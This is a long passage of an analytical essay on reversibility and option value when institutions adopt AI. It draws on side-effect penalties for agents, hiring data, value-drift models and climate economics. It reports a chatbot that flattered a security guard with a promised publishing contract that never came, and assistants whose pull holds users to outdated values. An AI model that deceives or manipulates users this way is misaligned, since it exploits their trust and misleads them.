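Tran suggests treating an institution's capability as a stock, which grows by the share of new opportunities it converts into lasting ability and shrinks as it loses expertise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two countries each train 1,000 people a year to evaluate AI systems. One retains 80% of them and loses 300 older experts, for a net gain of 500. The other retains 40% and loses 400 older experts, so it has no net gain. The two would look equal if we counted only training places. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow particular decisions over several years. Tran wants such studies to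 include successful corrections, systems that institutions cancelled, and systems they kept after a review.

### Relative reachability

Computer scientists have tried to define reversibility exactly, though only for AI agents in very simple worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room. If the agent is penalised whenever it can no longer return to a chosen baseline state, breaking one vase incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases has no reason to spare the rest.

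Their alternative counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline. $R(s;x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent could get from $s$ to $x$. The formula averages the loss of access over all states.

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. With all three intact, the agent can still bring about any of them. If it breaks one vase, four states become permanently unreachable and the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two makes the penalty 3/4, and breaking all three makes it 7/8. The penalty rises with the damage, as intended, but each further vase adds less, so in a large room the tenth would add almost nothing. The formula also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and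 colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, but for a disputed social trend that would bring back the argument about values.

The choice of baseline causes the most trouble. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to keep the world as it was.
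- What would have happened if the agent had never acted. An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step. This avoided both mistakes in the experiments. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

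Someone assessing a social change has the same choice. If they compare the present with the past, every change since then looks like a loss, including those that people wanted. Comparing it with a world that never adopted AI requires guessing what that world would be like. Asking what happens if nobody acts today is easier, but it can make a harmful decision look harmless. If a hospital's last teachers are about to retire, the training will end even if nobody acts, so a decision to stop recruiting trainees would seem to make no difference.

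Later work has refined the measure without settling on a baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks people might set it later, but leaves the choice of baseline to others. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that this approach is equivalent to relative reachability when actions have predictable results.

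Recent work on practical agents uses simpler scales. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded score rather than a yes or no. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly undone, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither undone nor compensated for. It argues that changing the tools can make an action easier to undo, but improving the AI model cannot. Similarly, a more accurate AI would not bring back the teachers a hospital has lost.

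### A reading of entry-level hiring

The fall in entry-level hiring is a good trend for trying these methods because the data are unusually detailed and the cause is still disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

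The gap has since grown. In the August 2026 update, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers in other occupations, compared with 13% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest, so about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer young people.

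Other studies offer weaker evidence in the same direction. IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) summarises Anthropic research that found a drop of roughly 14% in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports that Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning compared start-ups and found that entry-level staff made up 19% of the workforce at firms built around AI and 30% at others. The difference shrank to about four percentage points after they adjusted for industry and age. They add that if AI makes it easier to start companies, more start-ups could make up for the smaller entry-level share.

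MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the main rival explanation, that employers hired too many people after the pandemic and are now hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this. They control for shocks to each firm, so a company that cut all its hiring because of high interest rates would not produce the result. The decline also remains when they leave out technology firms, and it is concentrated where AI replaces tasks instead of helping with them. AI is therefore a likely cause of at least part of the decline. But if a firm had over-hired junior programmers in particular and then cut back on them, firm-wide controls would not remove that effect.

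This is partly a dispute about the baseline. Comparing 2026 with the peak of the boom counts the whole fall as a loss, while comparing it with a world without AI requires subtracting whatever the end of the boom would have caused anyway. The cause also affects whether hiring will recover without help, since a slump usually ends, but a machine that does junior work will probably keep doing it. Whatever the cause, the people who were not hired in the meantime are missing from the profession.

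An invented example shows what restoration would involve. A profession hires 10,000 juniors a year. Half of them leave, and the other 5,000 become senior after eight years. Hiring then falls by a fifth for five years, so the profession hires 10,000 fewer juniors and eventually has 5,000 fewer seniors. The number of seniors stays normal until year 9, four years after hiring has recovered, and by year 13 it is 5,000 short. Returning to 10,000 hires a year would stop the shortage growing but would not fill it. To fill it, employers would also have to hire extra juniors, each costing them, say, €40,000 more in pay and supervision than the junior's work is worth.

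Two reasonable assessors could look at these facts and disagree. Suppose one is a labour economist and the other runs a professional training body. Both assume the extra hiring starts in year 6 and continues for five years.

| Question | Economist | Training director |
|---|---|---|
| What has to come back? | 2,500 seniors, to supervise AI | 5,000 seniors, able to work without it |
| Who has to act? | Employers, as senior pay rises | Government, because employers poach trained staff |
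| How long does training take? | Four years, with AI coaching | Eight years, as before |
| Extra juniors and cost | 5,000, or €200 million | 10,000, or €400 million |
| Time to full recovery | Nine years | Thirteen years |
| Chance of success | 80% | 50% |

They could settle some of this. A trial started now could compare juniors who have AI coaching with juniors who train in the usual way, and in four years it would show whether the economist's figure was realistic. Past shortages might show whether employers train more people when senior pay rises. A trial could not settle whether the profession needs people who can work without AI, because that depends on how likely the AI is to fail and on how much they think human competence matters in itself.

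The disagreement hardly matters under the attention version of the reversibility test. Even the economist expects recovery to take nine years, and the problem would not show in the count of seniors until year 9, so both would want to monitor junior hiring now. The disagreement does matter under the burden version. The economist could say that employers will correct the problem when it becomes expensive, and that nobody needs to justify the trend in the meantime. The training director could reply that employers should have to justify a 50% chance of failure.

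Averaging the two assessments into "eleven years, 65%" would hide all of this. They should publish both sets of answers and explain which assumptions make them differ.

### Fallbacks that exist for the score

Publishing a single score would also give institutions a reason to improve the score without improving their ability to go back. If a regulator awarded points for having a contingency plan, every hospital would soon have one, whether or not it would work. If the regulator counted doctors qualified to work without AI, a hospital could include some who had not done so for years. A hospital could also hold its annual drill on a quiet day and move the hardest cases to the next.

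Passing a test means little if the institution wrote it itself. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on whether their software followed its own rules, and it passed them all. They point out that the expected answers came from the same rules, so the result shows that the software works as designed, not that the rules are right. A hospital that checks whether staff followed the contingency plan has the same problem, because they could follow it perfectly and still be unable to treat patients.

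A regulator could make this harder by choosing the date of the drill itself and giving little notice. Instead of a score, it could also publish how many patients the staff saw without the AI, how many they sent elsewhere, and which tasks nobody in the building knew how to do.

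## Whether later judgement will be better and free to act

Option value depends on whether the people running a hospital in ten years will recognise that they ought to go back to working without AI, and whether anyone will let them. A regulator can't learn either from an unannounced visit, which shows only whether the staff could manage without AI. For the health service that might stop teaching unaided diagnosis, stopping the teaching now was worth 1.4 and waiting was worth 3.6. The 3.6 assumed that the service would later know for certain whether the AI was dependable, and could then do whatever it thought best.

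### Poor judgement and forced choices

Suppose instead that the later officials judge correctly with probability $q$, whether or not the AI is dependable. As with an unreliable study, waiting is then worth $6.8q - 3.2$, which is more than 1.4 only if $q$ is above about 0.68. If the officials were right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, waiting would be worth only 0.88. A service can commission a better study, but it has little control over who will be in charge in ten years.

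Now suppose that the officials judge perfectly but have a free choice only with probability $p$. Otherwise they have to end the training whatever they have learned, perhaps because the finance ministry has already spent the savings. Waiting is then worth

$$3.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 3.2p$$

This is more than 1.4 only if $p$ is above about 0.31. The threshold is lower because a forced decision does harm only if the AI is undependable, while officials with poor judgement may also reject an AI that works. If a law might instead stop the service from ever ending the training, waiting would be worth $3.6p$ and $p$ would have to be above 0.39.

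A service can pass both tests and still do better by acting now. If $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.5, waiting is worth only 1.32, because the officials are free to choose only half the time and sometimes choose badly.

### Changes that alter the people who judge them

Officials may judge better later because they will have seen how the change went, at least elsewhere. But they will also have lived with it, which can alter what they care about.

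The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, describes experiences that teach people things they could not have known beforehand. Some also change people's preferences and their sense of who they are. Becoming a parent often does both. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully know what it will be like, and the person who later judges the decision will want different things.

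A student who never learns to diagnose without AI will not know what having that skill is like, and may not miss it. But today's senior physicians also have limited experience, since none of them has spent a whole career with an AI that reads scans better than they do. Later judges will know more about working with AI and less about working without it, so it isn't obvious that $q$ rises with time.

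Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies Paul's account to AI and borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. People opt when they knowingly face a choice that will change them and probably can't be reversed. They convert when someone pushes them into a new outlook, and they drift when they make small decisions without noticing that they are committing themselves. Ji argues that AI advice can make drifting feel like opting, because a ranked list of careers looks like a choice even if the user never asked what kind of life each would bring.

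One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot's messages praised his work, promised a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it, but nobody came. He eventually printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. The messages had encouraged the ambition that made the chatbot's advice seem good. The case is extreme, and Ji doesn't measure how often this happens.

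A change in values isn't always a corruption. Ji also draws on Agnes Callard, who uses "aspiration" for the way people work towards a value they only partly understand, as a student might take up classical music before she can fully appreciate what is good about it. The student's later approval seems better informed than her earlier indifference. A doctor who came to value the time AI freed for talking to patients could be in the same position.

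Economists have studied a similar problem with endogenous preferences, which depend on what people have already done. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote a childhood fantasy of a landscape that changes with the walker's path, so that he can get anywhere without going uphill. Similarly, suppose that doctors read scans unaided for ten hours a week, and that each year they would like to do one hour less than they are used to. They approve every cut, and after ten years they do none. At the start, they might have refused to go from ten hours to zero at once. After the ten years, they might also refuse to go back to ten, so they would endorse what they had at both points.

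Planners have to decide which of these preferences to count. In the oil model by Beltratti and colleagues, people's tastes change regardless of what society has done, and the planner measures later welfare by the new tastes. *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences* (Ayong Le Kama, 2012) instead assumes that people become more likely to change their preferences as the resource runs low. *Endogenous Future Preferences and Conservation* (Cunha-E-Sá and Costa-Duarte, 2000) finds that the best policy conserves less when uncertainty about future preferences depends on the state of the environment.

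That result should worry anyone who wants to apply such a model to a disputed trend. A planner who can change people's tastes, and who counts only the resulting tastes, can make the outcome score better by teaching people to want less. A health service could do the same by training doctors who never come to care about unaided diagnosis.

### Assistants that learn a person's past values

AI could also stop values from changing when they should. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants learn what they value and then influence them. For one person, the core of the model is

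$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M)$$

Here $V$ is what the person values, $M$ is the assistant's record of those values, and $E$ is the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. The person learns from experience at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$. The record always lags behind the person's current values, so the assistant pulls the person back towards what they used to value. The strength of that pull is $\alpha$, which the researchers call alignment strength.

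If conditions change steadily, the person's values trail behind by a time of

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

At the paper's usual rates of 0.05 for $w$ and 0.1 for $\lambda$, someone with no assistant is 20 steps behind. The lag is 40 steps when $\alpha$ is at its usual 0.1, and 100 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.4. An assistant that updated four times as fast would reduce the 100-step lag to 40.

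The full simulation had 1,000 people, each with an assistant. The people's values varied along 60 dimensions, 40 shared by the whole society and 20 specific to smaller groups. People also influenced their neighbours, and sudden shocks sometimes changed which values served them best. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull was stronger, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, a large shock came at step 30. People whose assistants had a weak pull ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull ($\alpha = 0.5$) remained badly adapted and kept using them.

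Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In the model, people decide how much to rely on an assistant by how closely its values match their own, and the two can match closely even when both are out of date. Under steady change, the gap between person and assistant doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so people have no more reason to give up an assistant that strongly holds them back than one that hardly affects them.

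The paper calls the result value lock-in, but after a single shock the core equations produce only a delay. A person closes half the gap in about 14 steps with no assistant, about 25 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 80 when it is 0.5. At the end of the 150-step run, people in the strongly influenced group would still have about 37% of the gap to close, but they would eventually close it if nothing else changed. Such a delay reduces option value only if the decision is due before people have caught up.

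The delay is worse if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose, in an extended version of the model, that they adjust to it as quickly as individuals learn from experience. If nobody has an assistant, norms then change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and to a sixth if it is 0.4.

Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for a real assistant. The experiments Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI can change people's minds. In one, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants moved away from their earlier views, whereas $\alpha$ represents a pull back towards them.

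The model also assumes that values should move towards $E$. The researchers acknowledge that if a society were drifting towards ignoring human rights, assistants that held people to their old values might protect them. Their proposed remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull and update faster whenever $V$ is far from $E$. To do so, the assistant would need to know which values suit the new conditions, and people disagree about this when a trend is disputed.

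### What later approval proves

Suppose that in ten years 90% of doctors approve of having given up unaided diagnosis. Their approval alone wouldn't show whether they had learned that patients do better or had adapted, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Later disapproval is hard to interpret too. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, Berggren (2026) argues that people who develop higher standards may report less satisfaction even though their lives have improved in a broader sense. Doctors who had come to expect near-perfect accuracy because of AI might be unhappy with results that would have delighted them in 2026. Berggren recommends adding measures of changing expectations, meaning and personal growth to satisfaction surveys.

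Comparing people under different policies is probably the best way to separate learning from adaptation. If a health service chose at random which hospitals kept the training, and 90% of doctors in both groups approved of their own hospital's policy, their approval would mostly reflect what they were used to. If 90% approved where the training had ended and only 40% where it had continued, there would be better support for ending it. This comparison is possible only while some hospitals still have the training.

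Doctors who have worked both with and without the AI are also valuable witnesses. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures are the ones to ask which is better. But doctors who learned unaided diagnosis first may be attached to it because they learned it first, and they will all retire. The service could instead present what it has learned to doctors in a country that never adopted the AI. If the evidence persuades them, their agreement can't be the result of having adapted to the AI. If it doesn't, the doctors who approve of the AI may still be right, because on Paul's account some of what they know can only be learned from experience.

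Surveys can partly correct for shifting standards. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik combine people's ratings of their current lives with their ratings of the past. With this correction, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with income, health and education. Suppose doctors rate their work at 7 out of 10 in both 2026 and 2031, but in 2031 they look back and rate 2026 at only 5. If they remember accurately, their work has improved by 2 points and their standards have risen by as much. But people who have adapted may misremember how things were, and doctors who started in 2030 have no earlier work to rate.

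A service could also write down in advance what would count as failure, and later judge the change by both the old standard and the new one. This fits Ji's proposal that institutions keep lasting records of the assumptions behind AI recommendations. When the standards conflict, someone still has to choose between them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If today's doctors rate the change at −8 and those of 2036 rate it at 6, equal weights give an average of −1, and the average is positive only if the later doctors get more than 57% of the weight. Pettigrew's proposal concerns one person's life, and it is less clear that it applies to two generations of doctors.

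### Futures in which nobody would use the option well

Writers on long-term risk have raised a more serious objection while discussing whether people who doubt that humanity's future will be good should try to reduce the risk of human extinction. One argument for reducing it is that survivors can always decide later not to spread through space, whereas extinction leaves no one to decide.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give this argument some weight but think it is limited. They compare later decisions with those we would want after ideal reflection. To decide against settling space on moral grounds, later people would need good enough values, a sound understanding of what settlement would be like, the will to resist strong economic incentives, and enough coordination to ensure that nobody settled it. People like that would probably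 have settled space in a fairly decent way. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI, and those agents would not use the option to stop.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same case about futures with suffering on an enormous scale. It asks why a world would be so terrible if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect carefully and change course. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who says that relying on later generations acts on the concern to prevent suffering in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

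In the health service example, officials need a free choice only if the AI turns out undependable, because otherwise they would end the training anyway. Suppose they always have a free choice when the AI is dependable, but only a quarter of the time when it isn't, because a service with a bad system is also likely to have a supplier that hides the failures. Overall they are free 70% of the time, more than twice the threshold of 31%. But the value of waiting depends on the 25%, so it is only $0.4 + 3.2 \times 0.25 = 1.2$, and they should act now. The same problem applies to judgement, because officials who approve every AI system will be right whenever the system is good but no help when it is bad.

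The objection leaves some option value intact. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate it at 0.07 in a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, option value would be about 0.22 with people who always knew whether the future would be good or bad and could always act on that knowledge, so roughly a third remains. Gloor also thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so, partly because later people may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

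A commenter on the essay complains that its title suggests option value fails in general, when the essay discusses only extinction. The complaint seems fair. An AI that misreads scans doesn't make health officials callous, and patients, courts and foreign doctors can still object. The essay's argument against relying on option value is much stronger for trends that weaken the people who would have to respond, such as the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

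People can also try to improve the later decision makers. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill, a philosopher, wants society to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which it could guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such a future could be likely even if very few possible futures would qualify. People might reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers looking for a way to build an aeroplane found one of the few ways of shaping metal that works.

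People who disagree about values, though, have no test as clear as the one engineers had, who could see whether their machines flew. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also says that the series doesn't discuss negative futures, which are the subject of the objection. Another commenter on the essay doubts that careful reflection would be enough even if humans stayed in control, since many people might still endorse harsh retribution or accept terrible risks for great benefits.

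Someone who distrusts later decision makers has a reason to settle the matter now, but not necessarily by going ahead. At the original 40% chance that the AI is undependable, ending the training now is worth 1.4, so the service would end it. At a 60% chance, ending it now is worth −1.4. A service that expected its later officials to approve the AI whatever happened should then try to bind them to keep the training, even though it would give up the chance to learn that the AI was safe.

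## The charge that the test favours the status quo

If a health service commits to keeping its old training and delays using an AI that finds tumours doctors miss, some patients will die during the delay, and their deaths are as permanent as the loss of a skill. Critics of the reversibility test can argue more generally that it requires people to ask what a change would destroy, but not what they would lose if nothing changed. If people only ask the first question, the answers will nearly always favour whatever already exists, however bad it is.

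The mistake is easy to make because a decision to wait looks easy to reverse. The health service could end its unaided training next month, but that would not bring back the patients who had died in the meantime.

The value of 3.6 for waiting left this out, because it was calculated as if the service would lose only the immediate saving of 1 by waiting. Suppose that waiting also causes deaths that amount to a permanent loss of $d$, perhaps because the service can't afford both the training and AI in every hospital. Waiting is then worth $3.6 - d$. Ending the training now is still worth 1.4, so the service should do so if $d$ is more than 2.2. If only a dependable AI would have saved those patients, the loss has a probability of 0.6, and $d$ would have to be more than about 3.7. Neither threshold depends on how easily the service could change its mind about waiting.

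### When the damage and the cure are both permanent

Climate economists ran into this problem in the 1990s. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had studied choices where only one option was irreversible, such as whether to clear a forest, but with greenhouse gases both options are partly irreversible. A country that emits too much carbon dioxide has to live with it for a very long time, and a utility that scraps its coal-fired power stations can't get its money back if climate change turns out to be mild. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) described how the prospect of learning more is therefore a reason both to emit less today and to spend less on equipment for cutting emissions.

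Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how long a government should wait before it acts. In his basic model, it can cut emissions to zero at a cost that it can never recover. The yearly harm from each unit of pollution, $\theta$, changes unpredictably over time. A conventional analysis would recommend the cut as soon as $\theta$ reached the level $\theta_0$ at which the expected benefits equal the cost. Pindyck's threshold is higher:

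$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,\theta_0, \qquad \gamma = \frac12 - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average growth rate of the harm, $\sigma$ is its volatility and $r$ is the discount rate. If the harm has no upward trend, the discount rate is 4% and the volatility is 20% a year, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as a conventional analysis would require. At a volatility of 40%, it should wait until the harm is 3.7 times as large. This is the usual argument from irreversibility, but here it favours delaying the regulation.

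Pollution is long-lasting in Pindyck's model too, but *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) points out that this adds no option value to cutting emissions early. The threshold is the same however much pollution has built up, so emitting more today doesn't prevent any action the government would want to take later.

Kolstad's climate simulations also favoured higher emissions. Pommeret and Prieur explain that negative emissions were never optimal in these simulations. Suppose, for example, that half of any pollution disappears each decade, and that a country which has emitted 10 units learns that it must keep the total below 8. Five units remain after a decade, so it can still emit almost 3 more. If it had emitted 20 units, 10 would remain, and it would have to take more than 2 out of the air. Being unable to remove pollution would limit the country's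 choices only in the second case.

Kolstad's theoretical work gives no general rule. Pindyck reports that if cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning means society should emit less at first, but that the effect is ambiguous if part of the cost is sunk. The effect then depends partly on how quickly the gas decays and how quickly the equipment wears out.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found a problem with the case for early cuts even without sunk investment. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein had worked out conditions under which the prospect of learning favours the less irreversible choice, and others under which it favours the more irreversible one. Ulph and Ulph showed that the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions, and they derived a condition of their own. Times Higher Education reported them as concluding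 that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would do economic damage and that raising them might even be beneficial. That goes well beyond showing that the model doesn't meet Epstein's conditions, which means only that his analysis can't settle the question.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to act sooner. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, assumed that nobody can predict exactly how much of a pollutant will build up. When this uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities favour opposite choices and no simple rule holds. When it is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. One reason is that damage in their model rises faster than pollution does. If damage is the square of the amount of pollution, a certain 10 units causes 100 units of damage, while an even chance of 5 or 15 causes 125 on average. They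 also found that waiting can be worthless when nothing is uncertain. If pollution is already falling, a delay reduces the benefit of cutting emissions but not the cost, so the government should either act immediately or not act at all.

Pommeret and Prieur included both irreversibilities and concluded, contrary to most earlier studies, that a society which ignores them may pollute too much. The cost of adopting a policy later mattered a great deal in their model. Society can pollute more now if the policy will be cheap, but should pollute less from the start if it will be expensive, because society can't count on adopting it.

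Someone judging an AI trend would therefore need to know both whether a loss is permanent and whether anyone will later want to reverse it. If doctors permanently lose the ability to diagnose without AI, the loss restricts a health service only if its officials will one day want that ability back, just as the country in the example is restricted only if it wants to remove pollution from the air.

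### Precaution in every direction

The burden version of the reversibility test resembles a strong form of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponent should bear the burden of proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein rejects this kind of rule because it "leads in no direction at all". A regulator that spends another year testing a drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. If the regulator must avoid every step that creates a risk, it can neither approve the drug nor delay it.

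Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They dislike losses more than they like gains, so a decline from the present bothers them more than a benefit that never arrives. They also tend to think of nature as safe and new technology as dangerous, and to overlook the side effects of regulation. Interest groups can take advantage of this. Sunstein says that European farmers have appealed to precaution to hold back American competitors, who rely much more on genetically modified crops. A profession that stands to lose work to AI could appeal to irreversibility in the same way, though its members might still be right about what society would lose.

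In later work, Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle for irreversible harm. When regulators face a loss they can't undo and don't know how likely it is, they should be willing to accept a loss to keep their options open, up to the option value of doing so. This avoids the paralysis because it limits how much they should give up. The health service, for example, should accept a loss of up to 2.2 from waiting. But the limit depends on how likely the AI is to fail and how bad that would be, and opponents in a real dispute will often disagree about both.

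A presumption in favour of restraint can also make sense as protection against poor decisions by later officials. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a society whose economic activity brings it closer to a tipping point that it may already have passed, since nobody knows where it lies. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the tipping point is still ahead and that society still has something to protect. New officials ignore this evidence and start again from a fixed belief. If they are too pessimistic, they think society has probably passed the tipping point, see less reason for restraint and allow too much activity. Under fairly broad conditions, a cap on early activity then makes society better off. If they are too optimistic, they may restrict activity too much, and the government may do better to require a minimum level, which Guillouet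 and Martimort call a reverse precautionary principle. Anyone using this argument for a general presumption against AI would have to show which mistake later officials are likely to make.

### Rights, and people who cannot wait

Some changes are good partly because they are hard to undo. A right to vote would protect nobody if the government could withdraw it whenever voters became inconvenient, so making it easy to revoke would be a defect. Limiting the reversibility test to disputed changes would not exempt basic rights, because people disputed most of them at first. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to give women the vote in national elections. In 1971 about two thirds agreed to it. An opponent in 1959 could have used the burden version to argue that supporters owed the country a stronger justification, because men could grant the vote in any later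 year but could hardly take it back. This claim about reversibility would have been correct, but he would still have been wrong to oppose giving women the vote.

The Swiss refusal was reversible, and men reversed it after twelve years. But the delay men had chosen harmed women, and those who died in the 1960s never voted in a national election.

An earlier argument for delay in the dispute between the hospital manager and the physician was that the manager should accept a small sacrifice to spare the physician a much larger one. That seems fair when he gives up something he wants, but it is much harder to defend when the burden falls on patients whom neither of them consulted. Similarly, suppose that caseworkers at a benefits agency have always treated one group of applicants worse than others, and that the agency keeps its old procedures for two years while it studies a fairer AI system.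 The agency could switch at any time, but some of the people it wrongly refuses may lose their homes before it does.

An economist could include these harms in $d$, the loss from waiting. That would account for their size but not for who bears them, because the calculation lets a saving for taxpayers offset a death or an eviction. People who object to the delay as unjust would not accept that exchange, even if the total favoured waiting.

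### Asking the same questions of restraint

The obvious reply is to apply the test to restraint as well. The health service would then list what it could never restore if it ended the training and what it could never restore if it waited. The Swiss voter would have had to count the women who would die without ever voting.

This makes the test fairer but much less decisive, because both lists will usually include something permanent. To compare the loss of a skill with the loss of 200 patients, people have to say how much each matters, and the test was meant to let them put that argument aside. The lists can still settle a case when one is nearly empty. For example, a hospital choosing between two equally good booking systems has no reason to pick the one that would destroy its old records.

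### Checking for bias

People can also check whether they prefer the present merely because it is the present, using a method proposed in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). Despite its name, the method is not about whether a change can be undone. One study the paper cites asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

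The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, the next question is whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels on either side, since few levels can be.

Suppose that AI reads 40% of a hospital's scans and a physician opposes raising the share to 60%. If she would also like to cut it to 20%, she passes the reversal test. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why 40% is better than both. She might say that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that disruption can justify keeping the status quo, and give the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system as an example. She might instead say that at 60% the hospital would close its training programme and could never reopen it. That is the argument from irreversibility,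 so the test can't refute it. But she has to state it to answer the test, and she would then need evidence that the programme would close at 60% and not at 40%.

Bostrom and Ord too quickly dismiss the answer that uncertainty favours the status quo. They say it does so only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. In the original health service example, the expected gains from ending the training exceed the expected losses by 1.4, but the service should still wait because it can learn more before it decides.

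Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, so people take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone starts to become more intelligent than before. Surely nobody would add more poison to prevent this. They conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even if there had never been any poison.

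The same reasoning is less reliable for AI in a hospital. Suppose a hospital loses a fifth of its radiologists to a five-year shortage and buys an AI system that exactly makes up for the loss. When the radiologists return, the managers keep the AI. By the logic of the double reversal test, they should have wanted it before the shortage. But suppose the AI makes a fully staffed hospital worse off by 1 unit, and removing it would do 3 units of harm. The managers should then keep it, even though they would have been wrong to buy it without the shortage. People may refuse to undo a change because of lock-in, so their refusal doesn't show that the change was good.

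### Steps that keep both courses open

A third reply is to look for a step that commits people to neither course. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), a companion to Kolstad's theoretical paper, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may increase flexibility.

The health service could do something similar. Suppose that waiting would cause a loss of 3, so that waiting is worth 0.6 and ending the training everywhere is worth 1.4. The service could instead end the training in nine tenths of its hospitals and keep the rest as a base from which to rebuild. If the base allowed it to restore the training everywhere at a cost of 2, including any harm to patients, the plan would be worth

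$$0.9 + 3.6 - 0.4 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 3.4$$

The plan is far better than either extreme, but only because the base lowers the cost of restoring the training. If that cost were still 7, the plan would be worth 1.4, the same as ending the training everywhere.

Partial steps can also leave some people waiting. Three Swiss cantons gave women a vote in local affairs in 1959 and 1960, and the rest of the country could see how it went. Women elsewhere had to wait until their own canton or the whole country followed. And some choices have no useful halfway point. A company can release an AI model to a few customers first, but it can't learn how a finished model would behave by training half of one.

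### The dispute over pacing frontier AI

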